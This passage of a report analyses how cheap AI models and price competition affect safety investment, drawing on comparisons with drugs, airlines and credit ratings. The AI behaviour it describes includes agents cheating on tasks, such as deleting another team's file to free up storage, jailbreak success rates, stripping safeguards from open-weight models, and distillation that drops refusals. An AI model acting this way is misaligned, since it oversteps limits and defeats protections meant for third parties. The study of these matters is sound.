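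This evidence is weaker than the vehicle study because Fitch did not grow in randomly chosen industries. In 2015, Bae, Kang and Wang found no link between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for other differences between industries. A study by Xia suggests that who pays may matter more than how many agencies compete. The quality of Standard & Poor's ratings of a company improved when Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, started rating the same company.

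Some AI customers may be more like drivers than patients. A business that finds refusals annoying might choose the model with the fewest safeguards, and competition for such customers would weaken safeguards even if prices stayed high. AI evaluators that depend on developers for their fees could be tempted to be lenient with them, as rating agencies are with the issuers who pay them.

### Why flying became safer as fares fell

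In 1978 Congress voted to end government control of American airlines' fares and routes. Critics feared that price competition would make airlines spend less on maintenance, which passengers can't see. Rose (1990), a study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, partly supported this fear. Less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, and the link was strongest for the smaller airlines.

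Yet accident rates, which had been falling for decades, continued to fall after 1978. From February 2009 to January 2025, no American passenger airline had a major fatal crash. Thin margins could still have made flying less safe than it would otherwise have been. If better technology and training halve the accident rate and thin margins raise it by 10 percent, the rate falls by 45 percent overall. The long decline therefore shows only that any harm from price competition was smaller than the improvement from other causes.

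The 1978 law ended controls on fares but left safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still had to approve aircraft, pilots and maintenance programs, so an airline could not legally save money by falling below the FAA's standards. FAA oversight did not stop every dangerous saving. In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed off California, killing all 88 people on board, after a poorly lubricated part of its tail wore out. The airline had lengthened the time between lubrications, and the FAA had approved the change.

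The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the FAA, traced the Alaska crash to the worn part and criticized both the airline and the regulator. Its investigations make hidden faults public and let every airline learn from one airline's mistake. They also help passengers and investors decide whom to blame. Mitchell and Maloney found in 1989 that an airline's share price fell after a crash only if the airline was at fault. Higher insurance premiums accounted for part of the loss, so insurers also gave airlines a reason to be careful. But insurers adjust premiums mostly after accidents, and they could not have set them fairly without knowing what caused each crash.

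No study has measured how much each of these institutions contributed. Airlines and drug manufacturers have both had a powerful safety regulator, so comparing them offers some clues. In 1996, a plane operated by ValuJet, a low-cost airline, crashed and killed 110 people. Investigators blamed the airline's poor supervision of a maintenance contractor, among other failures, and the FAA grounded the airline for several months. Passengers could fly with its rivals, but if the FDA closes a factory that makes half the supply of a vital drug, hospitals may have no other source.

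Plane crashes are also much easier to trace than bad drugs. Everyone knows which airline was flying the plane, but a hospital patient with an infection may never learn that it came from a contaminated vial. When AI harms third parties, it is closer to the drug market. The victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model helped the attacker, in which case neither customers nor insurers can punish its developer.

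### The cases compared

| Case | Could buyers see safety? | Who was harmed | Outside inspection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic injectable drugs | Hardly at all | Patients, and hospitals to a much smaller extent | FDA inspections, with leniency toward vital factories | Lower payments led to more shortages, many of which began with quality failures |
| English hospitals with negotiated prices | They saw waiting times but not death rates | Patients | No published death rates for most of the period | More competition, more heart-attack deaths |
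| English hospitals with fixed prices | Partly | Patients | Published information on quality | More competition, fewer heart-attack deaths |
| Vehicle testing | Drivers wanted a pass, not a strict test | People who breathe the exhaust | State oversight of garages | More competitors, more cars passed |
| Credit ratings | Investors could judge ratings only after some companies defaulted | Investors, who did not pay for the ratings | Little during the years studied | Higher and less accurate ratings in one study, no effect on ratings in another |
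| Airlines | Rarely before a crash | Passengers and crew | FAA rules and public crash investigations | Fewer accidents overall, but more at less profitable airlines |

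## How safe are the cheapest AI models, and who invests in them?

Many of the cheapest AI models have published weights, and these models generally do worse on safety tests than the best closed ones. Results depend much more on who made the model than on its price, and a developer's cheaper and more expensive models usually behave about equally well. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Developers and hosts of these models earn little by making them safer, and each can leave the work to the other.

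### Developers and hosts can each wait for the other

A popular open-weight model can have many sellers. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) followed 29 companies that sold access to open-weight models in late 2025 and found that 23 of them offered DeepSeek's V3 or R1.

Suppose safety training for such a model would cost $2 million and would be worth a total of $10 million to the businesses that use it. The developer sells 10 percent of the model's usage, and 22 hosts sell equal shares of the rest. By raising prices, the developer could recover at most $1 million and each host about $410,000. None of them would pay for the training on its own, although it is worth five times its cost. They could split the cost, but a host that refused to contribute could still download the safer model for free.

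A host could instead do the safety work itself, keep the safer version private and use it to win customers from its rivals. This would be profitable only if customers could tell that the version was safer.

Hosts have even less reason to prevent harm to third parties. If 22 hosts block requests for help with malware, a hacker can go to the one that doesn't, or rent chips and run the model without a host. Each host that filters requests pays for the filter and annoys some honest customers, yet prevents little crime. A closed model has one or a few sellers, so a single filter can cover all its users.

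Li and colleagues looked at features that customers do compare, and found that hosts' list prices stayed fairly close to the developer's own, while their speed, error handling and maximum text length varied much more. Sending each request to a well-chosen host would have cut the cost of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by 37.8 percent compared with using the developer's own service. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it would have nearly doubled the speed.

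The study mentions that hosts may also use different safety filters or store a model's parameters less precisely to save computing power, but it does not measure how these changes affect safety. Its formula for choosing a host weighs cost and speed against several risks, including timeouts, garbled output, billing errors and a model that differs slightly from the one advertised. The formula does not include misuse by other customers. A buyer has no obvious reason to add that risk, so a host earns nothing by preventing such misuse.

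### How a newcomer gains from having less to lose

An unknown developer also risks less by skimping on safety. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that a dangerous answer does more damage to established AI companies because they attract more attention from the public and regulators. The paper shows how this difference can help a newcomer catch up.

In their model, an established company and a newcomer each train a simple statistical model on a set of examples. Each company labels a share α of its examples with the answer that is most useful to customers and the rest with the safest answer. These answers sometimes conflict, so the trained model is a compromise between them. If the two ideals are a distance of 1 apart, a company with unlimited data ends up with

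performance error = (1 − α)²

safety error = α²

A company's reputation suffers if its safety error exceeds a limit, and the limit is stricter for the established company.

Suppose the established company's limit is 0.49. It sets α at 0.7, and its performance error stays at 0.09 however much data it collects. A newcomer with no limit can label every example with the useful answer. If its performance error after N batches is 1/√N, it overtakes the established company after about 124 batches.

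If the newcomer's limit is 0.64 instead, its α can be at most 0.8, so its performance error can't fall below 0.04. If the rest of its error shrinks as before, it needs 400 batches. With a limit of 0.5625, it needs about 1,320. The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two limits get closer and disappears if they are equal.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that a newcomer with a looser limit always needs only a finite amount of data, even against a rival with an infinite amount. They also consider an established company with limited data, using settings based on language models. Doubling that company's data at first doubles the amount a newcomer needs. Later, each doubling raises that amount by only about 68 percent, and eventually it has no effect.

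This gives cheap models another way to put pressure on premium ones. If safety work makes a premium model less useful to buyers, the quality gap between it and cheap models narrows. But the argument depends on safety and usefulness being in conflict, and the less they conflict, the more data a newcomer needs. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse hardly any ordinary traffic, so a rival would gain little by going without them. The newcomer's advantage may also be temporary, since a company that wins many customers attracts the same attention as the one it overtook.

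### Copying ability without copying safeguards

Distillation lets a newcomer catch up even faster. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, analyze a company that buys text from a better model at list price and trains a cheaper model on it. More text makes the copy better, but with diminishing returns.

Suppose buyers' tastes for quality are spread evenly, as in the earlier example, and running costs are zero. The original has a quality of 1 and sells for 0.40. A copy half as good would earn the most at a price of 0.10, where it would attract 40 percent of buyers. A copy with a quality of 0.75 could sell for 0.15, attract all of the original's customers and earn three times as much as the weaker copy, unless the original's developer cut its price.

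A company that copies a model by training on its answers has a strong reason to copy whatever buyers will pay for. Refusals that protect people other than its buyers add nothing to its revenue, so it has no reason to pay for text that would teach its model to refuse. A collection of good programming answers, for example, contains few refusals to help with weapons. Filters that run alongside the original model are not copied either. Good habits that appear in ordinary answers, such as admitting uncertainty, could carry over more easily.

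Sen and colleagues find that as the price of an original product rises, the amount of copying first increases and then decreases. When the original is cheap, a copy has to come close to its quality to win customers, and a higher price for the original makes that effort more rewarding. When the original is expensive, a mediocre copy can win customers on price alone. A premium developer that responds to cheap rivals by cutting a very high price may therefore encourage them to copy its model more closely.

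### How testers measure the safety of models

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced a Safety Index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones. It combines five sets of tests, one of which uses common tricks for getting around refusals. The score also includes the share of harmless requests that a model answers, at a lower weight, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. If refusals counted twice as much, for example, a model that refused 90 percent of harmful requests and answered 95 percent of harmless ones would score 92, while a model that refused everything would score 67.

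The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where people disagree about the right response, and most privacy questions.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where filters may be running. It tests open-weight models on its own machines, without filters, because a determined criminal could run them that way. This is a fair test of what a criminal could get from each model, but a closed model could score higher than an open one purely because of its filters, even if developers had trained both equally well. A business that uses an open model through a careful host may have more protection than the score suggests.

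Ubicloud, a cloud company, instead left out requests that a seller's filter blocked before they reached the model, and reported that open models matched the leading models on standard safety tests. Much of the safety advantage of closed models may therefore come from filters, which a host could add, rather than from the models themselves.

### Are cheaper models from the same developer less safe?

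Comparing models from the same developer removes many other differences, such as the developer's country and staff. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often models cheat when they work as agents. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of a model that had to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was using. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* scores models out of 100 on several aspects of safety, based partly on European law.

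| More expensive model | Cheaper model | Measure | More expensive | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Cheating (lower is better) | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Cheating (lower is better) | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 Mini | EuroSafeAI (higher is better) | 75 | 74 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | EuroSafeAI (higher is better) | 73 | 71 |
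| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek V4 Flash | EuroSafeAI (higher is better) | 70 | 71 |

Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra and cheats almost as rarely, but its safeguards are slightly weaker. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 2.3 percent of the time with Sol and 1.4 percent with Astra. For biological weapons, the rates are 3.3 and 2.9 percent.

The cheating test has only 25 scenarios, too few to distinguish between models this close together. The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The first two pairs also compare premium models with mid-tier ones, so only the EuroSafeAI scores cover models near the bottom of a developer's lineup.

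Google may be an exception. According to Faisal, Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of fast and cheap models, cheated in 62.8 percent of runs, compared with 8.0 to 19.5 percent for Google's newer Gemini 4 models. The older model's result could reflect its price, its age or both. Age matters at Anthropic, where Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and the newer Opus 5.5, which costs less, cheated in 4.1 percent.

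Most safety work is a fixed cost, so a company that has built tests and training methods for its best model can reuse much of that work for a smaller, cheaper one. An independent developer of commodity models has to build its own tests and methods or borrow someone else's.

### What publishing the weights changes

The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's test cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs, far more often than the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences in training spending, and perhaps in release date, are a more likely cause of the gap than open weights, since publishing weights does not itself make a model cheat. xAI's closed model, Grok 4.7, cheated in 50.9 percent of runs, more than any of the four.

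Protection against deliberate misuse is different because whoever runs an open-weight model controls it completely. They can leave out filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, judges that this is probably possible with every open-weight model. Since nobody can recall published weights, it warns that a release could be catastrophic and irreversible.

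CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, the model that Li Jianian installed on his own server. The model helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. It also appeared to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models. But CAISI noted that users who host such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards.

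Training a model to refuse is a weaker investment when its developer publishes the weights, because refusals then do little against a skilled attacker. They still help in ordinary products, where a careless or curious user might otherwise get a dangerous answer. Developers can do more about skilled attackers before publication, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data or checking what the model can do without its safeguards.

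OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level of biological ability that the company classes as high risk. Later users cannot undo this kind of test, and its cost is fixed, but a developer that earns little from its published weights has to fund it from other sources.

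The danger also depends on how capable open-weight models are. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best closed model 58 points on its index of general ability and the best model from an open-weight developer, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46. The gap was only 3 points on the previous version of the index, which relied less on private tests. This suggests that public tests may have overstated the open models' ability.

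A lag like this gives defenders some time to find and fix weaknesses with better models before criminals have the same tools. An open-weight model can still be dangerous, however far it trails the leading models, because the harm an attacker can do with it depends on its own ability. As the cheapest models improve, someone could do more harm with one that has no safeguards.

### Is the problem Chinese models?

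Many open-weight models are both cheap and Chinese, which makes it easy to blame a poor result on any of the three. Comparisons among Chinese models help to separate them. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports results from Holistic AI, a company that tests AI systems:

| Model | Safe responses | Jailbreaks resisted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2 | Over 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
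| Qwen3 VL 32B | 94% | 84% |
| Qwen QwQ 32B | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 | 81% | 42% |

All five models are Chinese, inexpensive and open-weight, but MiniMax M2 resisted as many jailbreaks as Claude while QwQ resisted only a third. Alibaba made both Qwen models, so even one developer's results can vary widely. These 2025 tests show that a cheap Chinese model can be well protected against ordinary jailbreaks, though they don't cover newer models.

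American models can also have weak safeguards. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest to break of the 24 models in Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026. Attackers succeeded in 11.4 percent of attempts on it, compared with 0.3 percent on the hardest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra. If each attempt succeeded independently at these rates, ten attempts would have about a 70 percent chance of breaking Nemotron and a 3 percent chance of breaking Terra.

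Closed American models differ almost as much. FAR.AI, a research organization, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it could reliably break the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

Some of the cheapest models come from outside China. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* listed two free models as the cheapest in July 2026, one from the French company Mistral and one from the Canadian company Cohere.

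### What the developers do and disclose

Tests of a model cannot show whether its developer would notice a new danger or delay a release because of one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their practices. Seven experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, such as dangerous-capability tests, protection for whistleblowers and plans for controlling more advanced AI. The table compares the companies' overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025). The last two columns show grades from July 2026.

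| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | 1.12 | 0.88 | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

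The average for the three Chinese companies fell from 1.04 to 0.74, while the average for the top three hardly changed. Part of the fall could come from the two new indicators in the July edition, which cover serious incidents and military use.

The last two columns fit the theory of hidden quality surprisingly well. The grade for current harms includes public tests of model behavior, privacy, and other matters that customers may notice. Zhipu and Alibaba score almost as well as OpenAI and Google on this grade. They fail on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders. Few customers would notice if a company skipped this work.

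The scores do not support a simple link with price or nationality. One company each from the United States, China and Europe received an overall F, and xAI scored below two Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. The grades also depend on what companies disclose. DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, so the institute may have missed some of their safety work.

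Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers each company will look for and how it will respond. The Future of Life Institute found no such document from Zhipu, Alibaba or DeepSeek, although it judged Zhipu more open than its Chinese peers.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, has tested Chinese models and found serious risks. It hides the models' names in most of its published results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so customers can't use those results to choose a safer model, though the developers may learn what to fix.

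### What could make cheap models safer

Shared tools reduce the cost of safety work for everyone. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* provides a test that also grades small open-weight models, so their developers don't have to design their own. The test uses single artificial prompts, not long conversations, and a good grade means only that a model seems no riskier than other available models. A developer of cheap models could earn that grade by matching the safety of competing models, and the benchmark would give it no reason to improve further.

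Fixing known faults is also becoming cheaper. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to find ways of reducing ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and giving in to jailbreaks. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

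If others can reuse such methods, the $2 million training program in the earlier example might cost $200,000. The developer could recover up to $1 million, so it would then have reason to pay for the program alone. But the methods need a good test to optimize against, so they help less with rare dangers that nobody knows how to measure. Users can also still undo the training.

Chinese rules give developers another reason to do some safety work. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers attributed the ratings of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely to regulation in China, not to the companies' leadership. They criticized all three for relying on government guidance instead of planning for the dangers of very advanced AI. Rules can therefore raise the minimum level of safety without giving developers much reason to exceed it.

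Business customers could reward developers that do more to make their models safe. Artificial Analysis built its Safety Index partly to help companies choose models, and developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft. Alibaba has one safety team for its models and another for the company's wider security. It also sells cloud services, so it can recover the cost of safety work from business customers even when other hosts sell its models for less.

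Developers that move upmarket have more reason to invest in safety, because they have more to lose from a scandal and a larger margin to protect. The evidence from Zhipu, whose GLM models now sell at mid-tier prices, is mixed. CAISI found GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but Zhipu's overall score fell in the Future of Life Institute's index, which rates company practices.

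Moonshot AI has moved further upmarket with its Kimi models. It had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro when Artificial Analysis ranked the model in October. Until a developer releases a model's weights, it keeps the revenue from the model and controls the filters around it, so it can earn back more of what it spends on safety.

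## How have the makers of premium models responded to cheap rivals?

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly responded to cheap rivals with cheaper models of their own. In the summer and autumn of 2026 they cut prices most at the low end of their ranges. Cheaper models gained some of the premium models' safeguards along with the abilities that made them necessary. Neither company appears to publish figures showing whether its total safety spending rose or fell. Both paused or delayed work on their most advanced models between August and November, but incidents and growing capability explain those pauses better than prices do.

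### Three ways to answer a cheaper rival

When cheap competition arrives, some companies add a cheap product and others stop selling theirs. Johnson and Myatt (2003) explain both choices with one theory in *Multiproduct Quality Competition*. They use the term "fighting brand" for a cheap product that a company sells to compete with a cheap rival. For example, after Hewlett-Packard brought out a cheaper laser printer, IBM added a version of its own better printer, deliberately slowed from ten pages a minute to five. The computer maker DEC instead left the home computer market in 1996, when competition there grew, to concentrate on expensive desktops and servers.

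A fighting brand can be profitable when buyers fall into distinct groups. Suppose 100 businesses want AI models, which cost nothing to run. Forty of them would pay $6 for a developer's best model or $3 for a simple one, and the other 60 would pay $2 for the best model or $1 for the simple one. With no rivals, the developer earns the most by selling only the best model to the 40 at $6 each, for $240 in total. If it also sold the simple model for $1, each of the 40 could buy that instead and get $3 of value for $1, a gain of $2. The developer could then charge at most $4 for the best model, and its total revenue would be $220.

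Now suppose a rival sells simple models to 50 customers at $1. The developer can then charge at most $4 for its best model, whether or not it also sells a simple one, and its revenue falls to $160. If it does sell a simple model, it earns another $10 from the 10 customers the rival didn't reach. Johnson and Myatt describe the best product as a basic one plus an upgrade. The developer now has competition for the basic part, worth $1, but not for the $3 upgrade.

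Dropping cheap products makes more sense when buyers' tastes vary smoothly. Suppose a developer earns $400 by selling 200 simple models at a profit of $2 each. Withdrawing them would let it charge $3 more on each of its 100 sales of its best model, but that would add only $300, so it keeps them. A rival then takes half of the simple models' sales and cuts the profit on each to $1, so they earn only $100. Withdrawing them would now raise the best model's price by only perhaps $1.50, because the rival's product would still be on sale. That would still add $150, more than the simple models earn, so the developer drops them.

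When many hosts sell an open-weight model at cost, withdrawing a small model doesn't raise the price floor, so the developer gains only the chips it frees. Selling a small model then doesn't lower the price of the best model, but it makes money only if the developer can run it more cheaply than the hosts can, or if customers will pay a little extra for the developer's name or service.

A developer could also open its technology. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model when it led the best open model by 10 points on a 100-point test. Large technology companies were more likely to open their models than other businesses. They can use outsiders' improvements in their own products, while a company that depends on selling access to its model gives up that revenue.

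Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, add that customers learn to use a model better as they build on it, which makes them less likely to leave. Published tools and technical information help customers build, but can also make a rival's model easier to adopt. If customers' experience with the model is not enough to keep them, the developer does best to be fully open and charge a high fee until they leave. If it is barely enough, the developer still charges a high fee but shares less. If it strongly discourages them from leaving, the developer charges a low fee to get them building, and can share more again.

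| Response | When it pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Add a cheap version, or cut its price | Buyers fall into groups, and the cheap version still earns something | IBM's slower printer, OpenAI's Luna models |
| Drop cheap versions | Cheap sales earn little and hold down the price of the best product | DEC's exit from home computers |
| Open the technology | The lead is small, and the company earns money from other products | Meta's Llama models |

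### Where OpenAI and Anthropic cut prices

At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in that family, by 80 percent, and the price of the mid-sized Terra by 20 percent. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, the company left the price of Sol, the largest, at $5 for input and $30 for output, and charged double for a faster version. Luna now cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, and scored about the same on an index of ability as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had launched in March at $2.50 and $15.

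This only partly fits the theory of fighting brands. Johnson and Myatt show that a company with no rivals will also sell a range of products if each step up in quality costs more to supply than the last. Small AI models are cheaper to run, so OpenAI had a reason to sell them even without cheap rivals. Cheap rivals are a better explanation for the size of the price cut than for Luna's existence.

Developers often argue that lower prices pay for themselves because people use more AI. If use of Luna responded to price as strongly as Demirer and colleagues found among companies hosting the same open model, an 80 percent cut would multiply use by six and raise revenue by 19 percent. But if running costs had been 10 percent of the old price, profit would fall by a third. Such a cut makes sense mainly if OpenAI expected to lose many of those customers otherwise or hoped to sell them something more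 expensive later.

Anthropic at first offered better models at the same prices. Claude Opus 5, released in July, cost the same as Opus 4.8 and came close to Fable 5 at half its price, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026). In August the company dropped the planned price increase for Sonnet 5. On September 1 it kept Fable's list price at $10 and $50 but made repeated text cheaper to process. It made its deepest cut at the bottom of the range, where Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth of the $1 and $5 that Haiku 4.5 cost at its launch in October 2025.

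On September 22, Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper models within hours of each other. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost 20 percent less per token than Opus 5 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna cost half the temporarily discounted price of their predecessors. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, attributes the releases to pressure from the companies' rivalry with each other and from cheap open-weight models.

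Anthropic's release of Opus 5.5 suggests that its rivalry with OpenAI was important. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1, until then Anthropic's best general model, on most of the tests that Anthropic published, even though Fable 5.1 cost two and a half times as much. IBM slowed down its cheap printer to protect its expensive one, but Anthropic undercut Fable 5.1 three weeks after releasing it. Anthropic would have had little reason to do that if it worried only about much weaker commodity models. But if OpenAI was about to offer similar quality for less, keeping Opus 5.5 weak or expensive would not have protected Fable 5.1.

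Whether these cuts reduced profits depends on the companies' costs. Both companies said they were passing on savings from running their models more efficiently, and Anthropic said a typical job cost 40 percent less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the financial technology company Ramp, told Nolan that the price war was making it harder for the companies to profit from AI. Both claims can be true. If a job's price falls from $1 to 60 cents and its running cost falls from 50 cents to 30, the margin stays at 50 percent, but each job contributes 30 cents instead of 50 to fixed costs such as safety research. The developer then needs two thirds more jobs to pay for the same research.

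### Developers in the middle

Price cuts by the premium developers put pressure on developers that charge slightly less. In July, the one-hour coding session described earlier would have cost 70 cents on GPT-5.6 Sol. It now costs 25 cents on GPT-6 Sol and 19 cents on xAI's Grok 4.7, if the models use the same number of tokens. A developer charging Grok's prices could have offered a saving of 51 cents in July, but only 6 cents by late September. It also faced competition from cheaper models such as Zhipu's GLM-5.3, on which the session costs 14 cents.

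The larger companies in this tier have other income. Google halved the price of its Gemini Flash models until the end of 2026, when it will double again, according to Franzen's list. Meta offers a "Contributor" version of its Muse Spark model for $0.10 and $0.20, compared with $1.25 and $4.25 for the standard version. It has also stopped giving away its main models. Xu and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026. As with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, withholding the weights makes it easier to pay for safety work.

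xAI has rented its Colossus data center to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware. This could be a sign that some chips earn more running a premium rival's models than xAI's own, though the price was reportedly low. Safety practices in this group have not all moved the same way. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's score rose slightly for Meta and fell by almost half for xAI. Neither change followed the September price cuts, so they can't have been a response to them.

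### When safeguards spread to cheaper models

Nolan is only partly right in reporting that Opus 5.5 came with safeguards against misuse in hacking, biology and AI development that Anthropic had previously reserved for Fable 5.1. In July, Anthropic had already said that Opus 5's safeguards matched Fable 5's, except that users could search source code for weaknesses. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reported that the company expected Opus 5's hacking filters to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's, and that its biology safeguards resembled those of the older Opus 4.8.

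The clearest addition in September was in biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and 5.1. In biology and chemistry tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, the restricted version of Fable. The safeguards therefore depended on the model's abilities rather than its price. If competition leads a developer to put dangerous abilities into cheaper models, such a policy extends safeguards to those models too.

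Extending a safeguard to another model costs little once the developer has paid to design and test it, but the cost of running it may still be a problem for very cheap models. Suppose a separate filter costs 10 cents per million output tokens. That is 0.25 percent of Fable 5.2's output price, 0.5 percent of Opus 5.5's, and 20 percent of Haiku 5.5's. A filter that reuses the main model's calculations, as Anthropic's newer classifiers partly do, avoids most of this problem because it costs less to run on a smaller model.

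False alarms are another drawback of filters, and how much they matter depends on what happens after one. When a filter stops a question to Fable 5, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says this happens in less than 5 percent of sessions. Suppose Fable's help in a session is worth $1 to a customer and Opus 4.8's is worth 80 cents. If 5 percent of sessions trigger false alarms, the customer loses an average of 1 cent of value per session when Opus 4.8 answers instead, but would lose 5 cents if those questions were refused. A developer with several good models can therefore use stricter filters than one with a single model, for the same loss to customers.

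With Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin against jailbreaks and accepted more false alarms while it worked on making its hacking filters more accurate. This is some evidence against a simple race to the bottom, because the model was meant to win customers who cared about price. But Opus 5.5 also depended more on those filters. When tested as an agent without them, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

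### What developers disclose about safety spending

American accounting rules require companies to report their total spending on research and development, but not how much of it went to safety. Securities filings describe dangers in more detail, but a company can warn of a risk without saying what it spends to reduce it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

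The best-known figure for computing power devoted to safety comes from July 2023, when OpenAI pledged a fifth of what it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that the team never received that much, and OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. DeepSeek released R1 eight months later, so the price pressure that followed R1 cannot explain the broken promise.

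The Financial Times reported in April 2025, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI staff and outside groups had days for tests that had once taken months. It linked the change to pressure to release models quickly. This evidence is partial, but it fits the earlier argument that a shrinking lead does more damage than a lower price.

Developers say more about what they test than about how much work the testing takes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the outside groups that tested the model before its release. Franzen says the company's automated test of the model's behavior covered roughly 2,000 scenarios. Neither fact shows how many people worked on safety or how long they had. Automated testing could let a developer try more scenarios while spending less, so a longer list of tests does not necessarily mean a larger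 budget.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI revised its rules for dangerous models in April 2025. Its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, said that if another leading developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

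There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. Suppose a safeguard stops 100 criminals from using a model. If 90 of them can get the same help from a rival model without the safeguard, it now prevents only a tenth of the harm it used to, while honest customers still face as many false alarms as before. But if every developer reasons this way, the most careless one can lower standards for all of them.

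In its 2026 scaling policy, which sets rules for developing more dangerous models, Anthropic said future safeguards may be difficult or impossible to achieve unless the whole industry acts together, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The policy also introduced risk reports every three to six months and allowed for outside review. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's stock market filing that the company would not slow development on its own.

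A low price would not trigger either condition. A cheap open-weight model could do so if it became dangerous enough. Anyone who runs it can remove its safeguards, and no agreement among the leading companies would cover everyone who has a copy. Cheap models therefore affect these promises more as they become more capable, even if their prices stay the same.

### The pauses of August to November 2026

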